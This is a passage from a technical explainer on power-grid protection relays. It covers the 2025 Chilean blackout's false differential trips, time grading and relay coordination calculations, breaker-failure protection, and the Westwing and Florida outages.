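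The line's owner, Interchile, had two relays at each end of each circuit, and every relay had differential and distance functions. Earlier that day the main communications module for the first set of relays had failed, which Interchile reported in a notice that took effect at 13:35. The differential function in the first set was inactive at all four line ends, but the second set was working normally over a backup channel, so both circuits still had full protection.

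At 15:13, people working for Interchile restarted the controller of a multiplexer, the device that combines signals onto a communications link. At 15:15:41, while the relays were resynchronising, the differential function at Nueva Pan de Azúcar reactivated on both circuits. After 9 milliseconds on one circuit and 8 milliseconds on the other, it sent a command to open the breakers. Each circuit had been carrying a steady current of about 990 amperes, and neither had a fault.

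The far end of one circuit also opened. The relay there measured a difference below its setting, and its differential function was still inactive. It tripped because it received a trip order from Nueva Pan de Azúcar, and its design gave that order priority over the inactive local function.

No relay in the second set tripped on its own measurements, but the set couldn't prevent the trip because one relay was enough to open the breakers. Requiring both relays to agree would have prevented it, but would also have left the circuits with no working differential protection for the hour and forty minutes after 13:35.

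The restart affected two protection zones because both circuits relied on the same communications equipment. The coordinator had prepared for the loss of one circuit, but the grid lost two within milliseconds.

#### What is known about the first trip

Interchile called the operation unexpected and was still looking for the cause when the coordinator issued *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* on 18 March 2025. According to the relay's manual, quoted in the investigation, the relay cannot detect some unequal delays in the channel without an external time signal from GPS. If it misses such a delay, it can't align the two ends' measurements exactly, and a high current through the line may cause a trip.

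This explanation is plausible, but the recordings don't confirm it. At Nueva Pan de Azúcar, the recorded operating and restraint currents were zero and labelled "Bad_quality", so they don't show what difference, if any, the relay calculated before it tripped. The coordinator's staff later wrote with more certainty about the trigger than about the mechanism. Velar attributes the trip to the manual resynchronisation, and *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* (Velar, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the reconnection of the channel.

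The coordinator and Interchile also disagreed about whether the work needed permission. Interchile described the restart as a routine diagnostic step on a channel that was already out of service. It had consulted the maker of the communications equipment but not the maker of the relays. The investigation concluded that Interchile should have requested planned work at a time of low current and physically disconnected the relays' trip outputs before resynchronising them. The coordinator says it would have reduced the power flowing through the corridor before the restart if Interchile had reported a risk to both circuits.

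#### Why the parallel lines followed

Most of the 1,800 megawatts had to flow south over the remaining route, a group of weaker 220-kilovolt lines. The northern and southern parts of the grid began to swing against each other. During a power swing, the current between the two parts rises sharply and the voltage in the middle drops, so V/I falls along the connecting lines as it does during a fault.

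On one circuit, a relay detected this low impedance in distance zone 2, received permission from the far end and tripped. On two more circuits, a function that blocks tripping during power swings operated for a little under a second. After it switched off, the relays detected the swing in distance zones 2 and 3, received permission and tripped. The coordinator asked the owner to explain why the blocking function had switched off.

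Those three circuits opened within about 10 milliseconds of one another. That left a single 220-kilovolt circuit carrying up to 2,800 amperes, 5.5 times its conductor's rated capacity, and its relay tripped in distance zone 1. Within 1.6 seconds of the first false trip, the grid had split in two.

The permissive signals did not prevent this mistake. They are good at distinguishing a fault on the line from one beyond it, but during a power swing centred on the line, both relays measure a low impedance in the forward direction, and each sends the other permission to trip. Differential protection normally does not trip on a swing, because the current that enters the line also leaves it. The relays on two of the lost 220-kilovolt circuits had differential protection enabled, but their permissive schemes could trip the breakers without it.

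The south, short of generation, collapsed within about five seconds, and the north within about four minutes. The coordinator counted 11,066 megawatts of disconnected demand, all that the grid had been supplying. Simulations by Velar and colleagues suggest that, even with the two false differential trips, the grid could probably have avoided a total collapse if generators and emergency schemes had operated as the rules required. The coordinator had an interest in that conclusion because the regulator was investigating its conduct too, but Velar's presentation also cites simulations by Chilean universities with similar results.

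In February 2026 the regulator fined Interchile 180,000 monthly tax units, about 12.5 billion pesos, according to El Mostrador's *SEC entrega primeras multas por el blackout del 25-F* (2026). The regulator held the company directly responsible for the origin of the blackout and for working on its equipment without proper coordination. It also fined the coordinator's board members, but 24 Horas' *Apagón del 25F* (2026) reports that an appeals court annulled those fines because the regulator had not proved specific negligent conduct linking the members to the outage.

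Velar writes that one of the measures that followed was an instruction to redesign the communications for independence and redundancy. Separate equipment for each circuit could keep one restart from affecting both circuits. A spare channel alone would not have prevented the first trip, because the backup channel was working when the failed one came back. Disconnecting the trip outputs during the work would have kept the relays from opening the breakers, whatever they calculated.

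## Setting the order in which relays act

Relays that measure current at only one point often have to wait for other relays, unlike differential relays. On a line fed from one end, a short circuit draws current through every relay between it and the source, and each may measure enough to trip.

Engineers put these relays in order by time grading, which means giving each one a longer delay than the next relay downstream. The relay nearest the fault trips first, its breaker interrupts the current, and the relays upstream reset before their own delays run out. If the nearest relay or its breaker fails, the next relay upstream trips when its own delay runs out.

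In the simplest scheme, each relay has a fixed delay. According to *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*, a chapter of the equipment maker Schneider Electric's engineering guide, the drawback is that relays closer to the source have longer delays, and fault currents are largest there. Many relays therefore use an inverse-time curve, which shortens the delay as the current rises.

### Calculating the delays on a feeder

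The most common international curve, called standard inverse, is:

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the relay's operating time in seconds and I is the current through it. The pickup, Is, is the current above which the relay starts timing. The time multiplier setting, TMS, scales the curve up or down. With a TMS of 1, the relay operates in about 10 seconds at twice its pickup current and in 2.97 seconds at ten times its pickup current.

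Suppose an 11-kilovolt feeder has relays at A, B and C, with A nearest the source. The largest possible fault currents just beyond A, B and C are 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 amperes, and the engineer has chosen pickups of 500, 300 and 200 amperes, respectively. The engineer wants each relay to act at least 0.3 seconds later than the one it backs up, a margin called the coordination time interval.

The calculation starts at the far end with the relay at C. It has no relay downstream that must operate first, so the engineer gives it a TMS of 0.05. A 2,000-ampere fault is ten times C's pickup, so the relay operates in 0.05 × 2.97, or 0.149 seconds. The relay at B must take at least 0.449 seconds for the same fault. The fault is 6.67 times B's pickup, for which the curve gives 3.62 seconds at a TMS of 1, so B needs a TMS of 0.449 / 3.62, or 0.124.

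With that setting, B clears a 3,000-ampere fault just beyond it in 0.368 seconds. The relay at A must then take 0.668 seconds to operate for the same fault. The fault current is six times A's pickup, and the curve gives 3.84 seconds at that multiple, so A needs a TMS of 0.174. With this TMS, A operates in 0.517 seconds for a 5,000-ampere fault just beyond it.

| Fault | Relay at C | Relay at B | Relay at A |
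|---|---|---|---|
| Just beyond C, 2,000 A | 0.15 s | 0.45 s | 0.87 s |
| Just beyond B, 3,000 A | No fault current | 0.37 s | 0.67 s |
| Just beyond A, 5,000 A | No fault current | No fault current | 0.52 s |

The largest fault takes the longest to trip a relay. Before the relay trips, the fault beside A would heat a given wire about 22 times as much as the fault beside C. Fixed delays of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75 seconds would be worse, so the inverse curve reduces this drawback of time grading but does not eliminate it. A local feeder can often tolerate a half-second delay, but a line beside a power station cannot, and its limit may be 0.15 seconds.

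### What the interval has to cover

Most of the 0.3 seconds allows for the time the breaker at C needs to interrupt the current and for errors in the relays' timing. The relay at C may run slow while the one at B runs fast, and errors in the current transformers can shift both. In an old relay with a rotating disc, the disc also keeps turning briefly after the current stops, which engineers call overshoot. The rest of the interval is a safety margin.

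Schneider Electric's formula for the margin doubles the relay's percentage timing error, adds 10 percent for the current transformers, and multiplies the total by the downstream relay's operating time. It then adds the breaker time, overshoot and safety margin. A modern relay typically has a timing error of 5 percent, an overshoot of 0.02 seconds and a safety margin of 0.03 seconds. If the breaker takes 0.1 seconds, the margin between C and B is 20 percent of 0.149 seconds plus 0.15 seconds, or about 0.18 seconds.

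If the engineer calculated every margin this way, the relay at A would clear its close-in fault in about 0.37 seconds instead of 0.52. Many engineers still use a fixed interval because it is less tedious, and the extra time also covers errors in their model of the feeder. An interval of half a second was once normal. Schneider Electric now gives 0.4 seconds for electromechanical relays and 0.3 for modern ones, and *Mitigating the Impact of Distributed Generations on Relay Coordination* (2021) uses a range of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds.

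A fixed interval can be too short for weak faults, because relays take longer to operate and their timing errors grow in proportion. If the downstream relay takes 3 seconds, the percentage part of the formula alone is 0.6 seconds. The engineer therefore has to check the margin over the whole range of currents, even though the TMS is based on the largest one.

### Shortening the wait near the source

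A steeper curve helps where the fault current falls sharply along the line. On the very inverse curve, t = TMS × 13.5 / (I/Is − 1), with the same pickups and intervals, the relay at A operates in 0.32 seconds instead of 0.52 for a close-in fault. But it is slower for weak faults, taking 2.9 seconds instead of 1.7 when 1,000 amperes flow through A.

An instantaneous element acts without deliberate delay when the current is large. The engineer sets its threshold above the largest current a fault at the far end of the line can produce, so it responds only to nearer faults. That largest current depends on which generators and lines are in service. *Efficient Extreme Operating Condition Search for Online Relay Setting Calculation* (2025) describes a way to search for the worst combination of generators and lines.

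On the feeder, the largest current for a fault at B is 3,000 amperes. Adding the 30 percent that Schneider Electric allows in a similar example gives the relay at A an instantaneous setting of 3,900 amperes. The relay now trips without intentional delay for the 5,000-ampere fault beside A. If the impedances simply add, the setting covers about the first 42 percent of the section from A to B. Beyond that point, the inverse curve still sets the delay, which rises from 0.58 seconds to 0.67 seconds near B.

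Part of the margin above 3,000 amperes must allow for the first moments of a fault, when the current wave can be lopsided and briefly exceed its steady value. The element's coverage also depends on a strong source. If generators shut down and the close-in current at A fell by 22 percent, it would no longer exceed 3,900 amperes and the element would cover none of the feeder. The inverse curve would still clear those faults, but more slowly.

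Zone-selective interlocking replaces most of the waiting with a signal. Each relay that detects a fault immediately signals the next relay upstream, and each relay might wait, for example, 0.05 seconds for a signal before tripping. If the fault is between A and B, the relay at B measures no fault current and sends nothing, so A trips after 0.05 seconds. If the fault is beyond B, A receives the signal and goes back to its normal curve. *An Adaptive Overcurrent Protection for Solar-based DC Microgrids Using IEC 61850* (2023) proposes a similar check for small direct-current grids, in which relays also change their settings according to which switches are closed.

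The order of tripping then depends on communications. If the signal from B to A fails, A trips after 0.05 seconds for a fault beyond B, and the customers between A and B lose power too. Some transmission lines also rely on blocking signals. MRO, a regional reliability organisation in central North America, reports that misoperations of overcurrent and blocking schemes often accompany faults outside the protected equipment. Such misoperations are more likely to cause several outages than those that happen without a fault.

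Distance relays keep delays from accumulating by dividing their reach into steps. With an interval of 0.3 seconds, distance zone 1 trips at once, distance zone 2 after 0.3 seconds and distance zone 3 after 0.6 seconds. Every line has the same steps, so a relay near the source is no slower than one at the far end, however many lines lie between them. Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues write that engineers have used distance zone 3 to back up neighbouring lines since the days of electromechanical relays.

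This works only if distance zone 2 of one relay ends before distance zone 1 of the next relay does. In the earlier example, the relay at P reaches 2 ohms past station Q. If the line from Q to R is 2 ohms long, distance zone 1 at Q ends 1.6 ohms along it. For a fault in the last 0.4 ohms, the timers at P and Q both expire after 0.3 seconds, and the relay at P can disconnect a healthy line. The engineer can shorten the reach of P's relay or delay its distance zone 2 to 0.6 seconds, but a shorter reach may no longer cover all of P's own line with a safe margin.

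### Ordering relays in loops and meshed networks

Delays alone can't set the order in which relays act when current can reach a fault from two directions. Suppose a source station S feeds substations X and Y through a ring of three lines: S to X, X to Y, and Y back to S. If every relay tripped on current in either direction, a relay set to act first for one fault would also act first for other faults where it should wait.

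Directional relays solve this by tripping only when current flows from the substation into the line they protect. The engineer imagines the ring cut open at S and sets the clockwise relays to trip after 0.1 seconds at Y, 0.4 at X and 0.7 at S. The anticlockwise relays trip after 0.1 seconds at X, 0.4 at Y and 0.7 at S.

A fault between X and Y then draws current both ways round the ring. The fastest relays, set to 0.1 seconds, face back towards S. Current at these relays flows out of the line into the substation, so they don't operate. The relays at either end of the faulted line trip after 0.4 seconds, and both substations keep their supply.

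Schneider Electric warns that full discrimination may be impossible when the ring has two or more sources. Suppose all three stations have generators. The clockwise relay at S backs up the one at X, which backs up the one at Y, which backs up the one at S. Each relay must be 0.3 seconds slower than the one it backs up, and no set of fixed delays can satisfy that for all three. Schneider Electric suggests opening the ring at one source with an instantaneous relay, or using unit protection for the section between two sources.

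Inverse curves sometimes make a solution possible because each comparison takes place at a different current. On the feeder, with the pickups already chosen, the requirements at the largest fault currents are:

3.62 × TMS(B) − 2.97 × TMS(C) ≥ 0.3

3.84 × TMS(A) − 2.97 × TMS(B) ≥ 0.3

The engineer can solve these one at a time, starting from C. A meshed network has no far end to start from because its lines form many overlapping loops, and changing one relay's settings can disrupt its coordination with several others. The task becomes a constrained optimisation problem of finding the fastest settings that keep every required interval.

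*A Probabilistic Approach to Adaptive Protection in the Smart Grid* (2023) formulates relay coordination as a problem of minimising the total operating time of primary and backup relays. Each backup must be slower than its primary by at least the minimum interval, and every setting must stay within its permitted range. The full problem is not convex, so a solver may return a solution that is not the best one. Fixing some settings in advance leaves a linear program, which is much easier to solve.

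Solving for a whole grid at once can still take too long. *Fast Searching of Extreme Operating Conditions for Relay Protection Setting Calculation* (2025) compares this with the older method of working through neighbouring relays level by level, which finds reasonable settings fairly quickly but doesn't guarantee the fastest ones overall. If a network's constraints contradict one another, no optimiser can satisfy them all, and the engineer has to add unit protection, accept an imperfect order for some faults or change the network.

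### What a coordination study must show

Before new settings go into service, engineers run a coordination study, which NERC defines as an analysis of whether protection systems operate in the intended sequence during faults. *Protection System Standards* (2024), from Texas RE, the reliability organisation for Texas, lists the steps. The engineer chooses the part of the network to study and the operating conditions to test, checks the models, pairs each primary relay with its backups, simulates faults and writes up the results.

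For each pair, engineers have to show that the primary relay acts first, with enough margin before the backup, that each relay detects the weakest fault it is responsible for, and that normal load doesn't trip either one. Relays typically reset only when the current falls to about 95 percent of the pickup, so the 500-ampere pickup at A allows a load of no more than about 476 amperes. Engineers repeat these checks with equipment out of service, because an outage can change the size and path of the fault current.

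NERC's *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*, a mandatory standard for North America's main grids, requires owners to have a process for developing relay settings. They must review the model of fault currents and have the proposed settings checked. If their equipment connects to another company's, they must also send that company the proposed settings and deal with any problem it identifies before putting the settings into service. FERC's *Order No. 847* (2018) approved the standard, which took effect on 1 April 2021.

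The standard lets owners decide what counts as coordinated, because NERC considers a single definition impractical when companies' networks and protection philosophies differ. Neighbouring owners may also agree, on engineering judgement, to leave some problems unresolved. An approved study may therefore include pairs of relays that would act in the wrong order, but the owners should know which pairs those are.

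A study also depends on its model of the grid. *A Systematic Approach to Meet NERC PRC-027-1 Requirements* (Patel, Paraiso and colleagues, 2022) describes the difficulty at the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which owns about 300 miles of transmission lines that feed its pumping plants. Much of the system dates from the early 1930s, and many of the original manufacturers have closed. One engineer generally looked after the settings, keeping paper calculations in binders and electronic copies in personal folders. When experienced staff retired, the district lost much of their knowledge of the reasons for the settings. Patel and colleagues call the process "more of an art than a science" and recommend writing down the philosophy and assumptions behind each setting.

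Fault currents change as the grid does, so the standard also requires regular checks. Owners can repeat the study at least every six years, or compare fault currents with a baseline at least that often and repeat the study if the currents have changed by 15 percent or more. In NERC's example, a rise from 10,000 to 11,250 amperes requires no study, and the baseline stays at 10,000. A later rise to 11,500 does require one, because the total change is measured from the original baseline.

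On the feeder, a 15 percent increase in the current beyond C would shorten the interval between C and B from 0.30 to about 0.28 seconds, which still exceeds the calculated margin of 0.18 seconds. The threshold would leave less room for error on a feeder whose engineer had already set the interval to its minimum. New generators connected along a feeder can also shorten the interval so much that the backup relay trips first.

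Differential relays are exempt from these periodic checks, but their backup overcurrent or distance functions can still trip for faults elsewhere if engineers leave those functions out of the study.

### How miscoordination appears in event records

A wrong delay can go unnoticed for years, until a fault occurs where the delay matters. Suppose someone enters C's TMS of 0.05 at B as well. For a fault just beyond C, the relay at C trips after 0.149 seconds and the relay at B after 0.181. C's breaker needs another 0.1 seconds after its relay trips to interrupt the current, so the relay at B trips before the current stops, and B's breaker opens too. Customers between B and C lose their supply although the fault lies beyond them.

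The relays' recordings show two trip commands 32 milliseconds apart, both issued while 2,000 amperes were still flowing. If B had tripped at 0.45 seconds, the recordings would suggest that C had failed and B had worked as intended as the backup. Investigators need accurately synchronized clocks to tell which happened, since an error of 50 milliseconds could reverse the apparent order of the trips. The extra trip also gives crews a longer stretch of line to search for the fault.

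*Protection System Misoperations* (2024), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists a 138-kilovolt breaker that tripped unnecessarily in the second quarter of 2024 because the instantaneous setting for ground faults was wrong. WECC, which monitors reliability on the western grid, attributes many setting errors there to ground overcurrent relays and takes this as a sign that most schemes favour dependability.

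WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 88 of 214 misoperations to incorrect settings, up from 55 the year before, even though the overall misoperation rate fell to 4.55 percent, its lowest in five years. WECC suggests that unfamiliar new relays and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed. In the ReliabilityFirst region of the eastern United States, incorrect settings caused 23 of 133 misoperations in 2024.

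These figures don't isolate miscoordination. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) uses this category for any error in the issued settings, including errors caused by an inaccurate model. Some miscoordination may appear under other causes, for example when a technician loads the right settings into the wrong relay.

A relay can also act too slowly. An incorrect setting caused the western grid's highest-impact misoperation between 2020 and 2024, as measured by impact score, which was a delayed trip for a fault on a 345-kilovolt transformer breaker. In the last quarter of 2025, WECC counted six cases in which relays tripped late or failed to trip during a fault, more than in a typical quarter. WECC considers such cases more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault lasts longer than planned and relays farther away have to clear it.

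## Providing for a relay or breaker that fails

Engineers assume that any part of a protection system may fail just when a fault occurs. They can't provide for every combination of failures, so they usually design for one failure at a time. *Case Study* (Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Xcel Energy and Great River Energy, two utilities that operate in Minnesota, do this.

### Four ways to clear one fault

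Suppose a short circuit occurs on a left-hand line at the substation described earlier, where a tie breaker joins two busbars with three lines each. The line's primary protection opens the breaker at each end. A duplicate primary system measures the same fault and signals the same breakers to open. It operates at the same time as the first system, so a failure in one of them causes no delay.

If the line's breaker at the substation sticks closed, a second relay can't help. Breaker-failure protection starts a timer when a relay orders the breaker to open. If current is still flowing when the timer runs out, the protection opens the other two left-hand line breakers and the tie breaker. Breaker-failure protection also clears faults in the blind spot beside a breaker.

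Relays at the far ends of the other lines provide remote backup. They detect the fault beyond their own lines and trip if it lasts long enough. They don't depend on equipment inside the substation, but they can open only their own breakers, so the whole substation loses its supply.

| Protection | What triggers it | What it opens | Lines lost, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | A fault in its protection zone | The breaker at each end of the line | 1 |
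| Duplicate primary | The same fault, measured separately | The same two breakers | 1 |
| Breaker-failure | A trip order, with current still flowing when the timer ends | The other breakers on the left busbar | 3 |
| Remote backup | A fault beyond the relay's own line that outlasts its delay | The far ends of the five healthy lines | 6 |

NERC uses "redundancy" only for duplicates that are each fast enough to meet the grid's requirements. Backup protection is usually slower and may disconnect more of the grid.

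Infeed also makes remote relays overestimate the distance to the fault. If the five healthy lines supply equal currents, a fault 1 ohm along the faulted line appears to be 5 ohms beyond the substation. The engineer can give the relay a longer reach, but it may then trip on heavy load as if it were a fault.

At many large substations, each line connects through two breakers and shares one of them with a neighbouring line. If the shared breaker fails to open during a fault on one line, the other line keeps feeding the fault from its far end. The breaker-failure relay must then send a transfer trip to the breaker at that end, and the same signal can block automatic reclosing. Xcel normally provides transfer trips on lines above 100 kilovolts, and both utilities require two channels at 345 kilovolts and above.

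Without a channel, the remote relay has to clear the fault by itself. Mulawarman and colleagues give an example in which it has a short reach with a 30-cycle delay and a longer reach with a 120-cycle delay. At first only the longer reach covers the fault. After about 27 cycles, the local breaker-failure relay has disconnected the other sources, and the fault comes within the shorter reach. The relay would normally begin its 30-cycle wait then and clear the fault after a total of 61 cycles. Great River Energy starts the 30-cycle timer when the longer reach first detects the fault, which reduces the total to 34 cycles.

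### A breaker-failure time budget

The total time to clear a fault after a breaker sticks is the sum of the times each step takes. In this 60-hertz example, the relay operates in one cycle and each breaker takes two cycles to interrupt the current.

| Step | Time in cycles | Total elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| The relay detects the fault and orders a trip | 1 | 1 |
| The breaker-failure timer runs out | 7 | 8 |
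| The lockout relay operates | 1 | 9 |
| The neighbouring breakers interrupt the current | 2 | 11 |

Eleven cycles is about 183 milliseconds. The timer allows two cycles for the original breaker, one for the current detector to reset and four as a margin. If the breaker works, the current stops after three cycles and the detector resets by the fourth, four cycles before the timer runs out. With little or no margin, a slow but working breaker could cause the substation to lose a busbar.

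Great River Energy calculates its timers this way, with a margin of four to eight cycles. Xcel doubles the breaker's time and adds one cycle, which would give five cycles here, but it never sets a timer below seven.

Whether 11 cycles is fast enough depends on the critical clearing time, which is the longest a particular fault can last before generators fall out of step with the grid. Suppose it is 12 cycles, or 200 milliseconds. Breaker-failure protection clears the fault with one cycle to spare. If all the breakers took three cycles instead of two, the timer and the last step would each be a cycle longer, and the total of 13 cycles would be too long.

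Remote backup would be too late even with fast breakers. A distance zone 2 delay of 0.3 seconds is 18 cycles, and the breaker's opening time brings the total to at least 20. Mulawarman and colleagues give typical times of 14 to 30 cycles for distance zone 2, and delays of 45 to 90 cycles for settings meant specifically for remote backup.

A simplified calculation shows how much those extra cycles matter. Suppose a generator's rotor is normally 30 degrees ahead of the rest of the grid, and a fault stops the generator from sending out any power. Its turbine keeps driving it, so after t seconds the rotor's lead in degrees is:

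lead = 30 + 21,600 × t² / (4 × 4.4)

The 21,600 is the number of degrees in one second of a 60-hertz wave. The 4.4 is the energy stored in the spinning machine, in seconds of its full output. The lead reaches 71 degrees after 11 cycles, 79 after 12 and 166 after 20. If the generator's connection to the grid is as strong after the fault as before, the grid can pull the rotor back only if the fault clears before the lead reaches about 80 degrees.

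Remote backup can still limit damage after the generators have fallen out of step, and it may be fast enough on lower-voltage lines, where stability allows more time to clear a fault. Breaker-failure protection can also be too slow, as an 11-cycle scheme would be if the critical clearing time were 9 cycles.

### Preventing false trips and reclosing

A false breaker-failure trip can disconnect a healthy busbar, so the logic normally requires both a trip order and a measured current. Xcel sets the current detector at 150 percent of the circuit's rating or 60 percent of the smallest fault current it must detect, whichever is lower. On a circuit rated at 1,000 amperes with a smallest fault current of 1,500 amperes, the setting is 900 amperes. Normal load could exceed that, and a false trip order alone would then start and complete the breaker-failure sequence.

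Great River Energy's breaker-failure logic sends another trip signal to the original breaker before opening the others. If the first trip signal was false, that breaker opens, the current stops and the rest of the busbar stays in service. Xcel doesn't use this step. It runs breaker-failure protection on one separate relay so that engineers know exactly where the function is. Great River Energy usually runs it in both the primary and duplicate relays.

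The breaker-failure relay trips the neighbouring breakers through a lockout relay, which has many output contacts and a mechanical latch. Once the lockout relay operates, it blocks those breakers from closing until a person resets it. Automatic reclosing could send current back through the failed breaker into the fault, so a person has to find and isolate that breaker before putting the busbar back into service.

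### Keeping the protections independent

Two relays don't provide much redundancy if both need the same part to trip the breaker. That part is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops every path that should have tripped the breaker. NERC (2009), a proposal for a new standard, lists eight kinds of component to check: current sources, voltage sources, relays, communications channels, control wiring, auxiliary trip relays, trip coils and the station's battery supply.

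Xcel and Great River Energy normally give each relay its own current transformers, and they require two trip coils in each breaker. Xcel also prefers different hardware for the two relays, so that a flaw in one design doesn't disable both. Voltage transformers are bulky and expensive, so relays often share one, with a separate output winding for each. A break in the shared input winding can give both distance relays a false voltage reading. A line differential relay keeps working because it doesn't need the voltage.

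The battery is harder to duplicate. If a substation has only one and it fails completely, the two primary systems and the breaker-failure protection can all fail with it, leaving only remote backup. Great River Energy requires two batteries at 230 kilovolts and above, while Xcel installs two only at selected critical substations.

Neither Xcel nor Great River Energy explicitly designs its backup relays to cover a complete battery failure, which both consider very rare now that monitors can detect a weakening battery. Xcel's longer reaches may still cover such a failure in some places. Great River Energy accepts the risk because longer reaches require more complicated settings, and it considers human error a far more common cause of wrong trips. Accepting the risk is reasonable if the monitoring works and someone responds to the alarms.

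### One relay at Westwing

On 14 June 2004, a fault near Phoenix, Arizona, lasted almost 39 seconds because two kinds of protection shared one small relay. It started at a contaminated insulator on the 230-kilovolt line between the Westwing and Liberty substations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated because the disturbance shut down all three reactors at the Palo Verde plant, 47 miles away.

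According to the NRC's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2004), relays at Liberty detected the fault, opened the line there and sent a transfer trip to Westwing. An auxiliary relay at Westwing was supposed to pass the trip signal to two breakers. It had four output contacts, two for each breaker, and a single lever moved all of them. One breaker opened, but the contacts for the other did not close.

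The second breaker had two trip coils and two breaker-failure relays. The same contacts energised the trip coils and started the breaker-failure relays, so neither relay received a start signal. The duplicate parts did not help because they all depended on the auxiliary relay.

Lines across the region kept feeding the fault until their own relays tripped. Three lines between Palo Verde and the Hassayampa switchyard tripped at almost the same time. The plant had counted them as separate sources of outside power, but each had a function for detecting broken conductors that tripped the line after about five seconds of unbalanced current, and the fault kept the current unbalanced for that long on all three. They tripped 12 seconds after the fault began according to the timestamps in NRC's *Preliminary Sequence of Events*, or about 17 seconds according to the full report.

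The reactors disconnected after about 28 seconds, and the last line feeding the fault opened at 38.868 seconds, more than 200 times the 11-cycle budget. The region lost nearly 5,500 megawatts of generation, including the output of six units at two other plants. NERC later put the loss at about 5,000 megawatts and said the event could have collapsed the entire western grid.

Testing had not revealed the problem in time. Westwing received annual maintenance, and inspectors saw no contamination or deterioration on the failed relay. The utility, Arizona Public Service, already had two auxiliary relays on each of its newer lines. It added a second for each of the two lines that had only one, and wired each relay to separate trip coils. Engineers also disabled the broken-conductor function on the Hassayampa lines and used other relays to perform it.

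A similar weakness appeared in the Broad River disturbance of August 2007. A single lockout relay both tripped breakers and started the breaker-failure timers. Seven generating units with a combined output of 871 megawatts disconnected at three plants.

### Protection switched off in Florida

A Florida Power & Light engineer was trying to find out why a 138-kilovolt switch had malfunctioned at the Flagami substation in Miami. On 26 February 2008, the engineer disabled both the primary and the breaker-failure protection and opened the switch while it was live, to time its movement. An arc formed and spread until it short-circuited all three wires.

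Remote backup cleared the fault after 1.7 seconds, or 102 cycles, according to the final report from the Florida Reliability Coordinating Council, FRCC (2008). Relays at nine line ends tripped in distance zone 2. Relays at three others didn't trip because the currents kept changing as lines opened, so relays farther away had to act.

Twenty-two transmission lines opened, and about 1,350 megawatts of customer demand near the fault lost supply. Automatic equipment disconnected another 2,300 megawatts of demand in response to falling frequency. The region also lost about 4,300 megawatts of generation, including two nuclear units near Miami. Operators restored power to all customers within about three hours.

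FRCC used simulations to separate the effect of the long fault from that of losing so much equipment. In the real event, the frequency in southeast Florida ranged from 59.38 to 60.64 hertz. When investigators simulated the same loss of lines and generators without the fault, the frequency ranged only from 59.73 to 60.13 hertz. The delay in clearing the fault was therefore the main cause of the frequency swings.

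According to T&D World's *Florida Outage* (2008), Florida Power & Light said that the engineer had acted without authorisation and that its procedures did not allow anyone to disable both levels of protection at once. FRCC agreed that the work broke documented practice, but it also found that the company had no adequate procedure for supervisors or system operators to approve removing protection. The engineer could therefore disable both levels without anyone else's approval.

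Faulty equipment also contributed. A gauge failed to show that the switch had lost its insulating gas, and a correct reading would probably have stopped the work. FRCC considered the substation's protection appropriate by industry standards. It concluded that no practical monitor can cover every trip circuit that has test switches, so utilities need procedures that prevent people from removing protection from live equipment.

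### What the rules require

NERC's *Relay Maintenance Practices* (2008) went to utilities four months after the Florida blackout. It called on them to review their maintenance practices and how relay staff communicate with system operators, but NERC marked it informational only. In Florida, more than 500 system operators and field staff received formal training and testing on the region's policy for taking relays out of service.

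Rules on single points of failure took longer. NERC's older planning standards mentioned redundancy only vaguely, and their replacements left it out. In 2009, NERC proposed to require redundancy where the grid needed it to meet performance limits, instead of at fixed voltage levels. Engineers would simulate a fault and a failed protection component together, then check whether the remaining protection was fast enough. If a slower backup was adequate, the utility wouldn't have to add a duplicate.

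Some officials doubted that a new standard was necessary. NERC (2011) records opening remarks at a technical meeting that only 5 of 133 events had involved protection problems and that the discussion need not lead to a standard. But this count doesn't measure severity, and a single such event can do extensive damage, as it did at Westwing.

FERC had already raised the issue in Order No. 754 in September 2011 and ordered NERC to start a process to address it. NERC's *Request for Data or Information* (2012) then proposed to collect data from utilities. According to Balch & Bingham's *NERC Submits Report on Protection System Single Points of Failure* (2015), the data showed that the risk was not endemic but still called for further action.

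NERC's *Standards Authorization Request Form* (2015) requested changes to TPL-001-4, the standard that sets which failures planners must study. A comment in NERC (2015) describes the main change as replacing "relay" with "components of protection system". Under that wording, planners would study the failure of an auxiliary relay like the one at Westwing. The change wouldn't stop someone from switching off working protection, as happened in Florida.

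The revised standard is TPL-001-5. In November 2025, Mulawarman and colleagues cited it as NERC's requirement for redundancy.

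## Preventing backup relays from spreading a disturbance

A relay can open only the breakers wired to it, but opening them affects equipment far outside its protection zone. When the relay disconnects a line, the power that line was carrying moves to other lines at once, and no setting in the relay limits how much each of them receives.

Suppose three identical lines join two stations, and each can carry 800 megawatts continuously. They are carrying 600 megawatts each when lightning strikes one of them. Its relays clear the fault in under a tenth of a second by opening only the breakers at its two ends, which satisfies the selectivity requirement. The other two lines now carry 900 megawatts each, an eighth above their continuous limit.

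Operators limit the flow beforehand so that losing one line doesn't overload the others. If they keep the three lines to a total of 1,600 megawatts, any one of them can trip and the other two stay within their ratings. The relay's wiring restricts only the action it can take, so limiting the consequences depends entirely on the operators' planning. That planning usually covers the loss of one line and assumes that the others stay connected while they carry the extra power. In 1965, 2003 and 2012, backup relays disconnected heavily loaded lines that had no fault, and very large blackouts followed.

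### How heavy load resembles a distant fault

Zone 3 is usually a distance relay's longest reach. It covers faults well beyond the far end of the line, in case the relay or breaker there fails. Impedance increases with the length of line between the relay and the fault, so the relay has to trip at a fairly high impedance to cover distant faults. Heavier load lowers the impedance the relay measures towards that level, because the line carries more current and its voltage usually sags.

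For example, a relay might protect a 345-kilovolt line rated at 2,000 amperes, with an impedance of 40 ohms. The next line has an impedance of 30 ohms, and other sources at the station between the two lines add twice the relay's own current. With this infeed, the next line carries three times the relay's current, so a fault at its far end appears to the relay to be 40 + 3 × 30, or 130 ohms away. The engineer sets distance zone 3 to 140 ohms to cover it.

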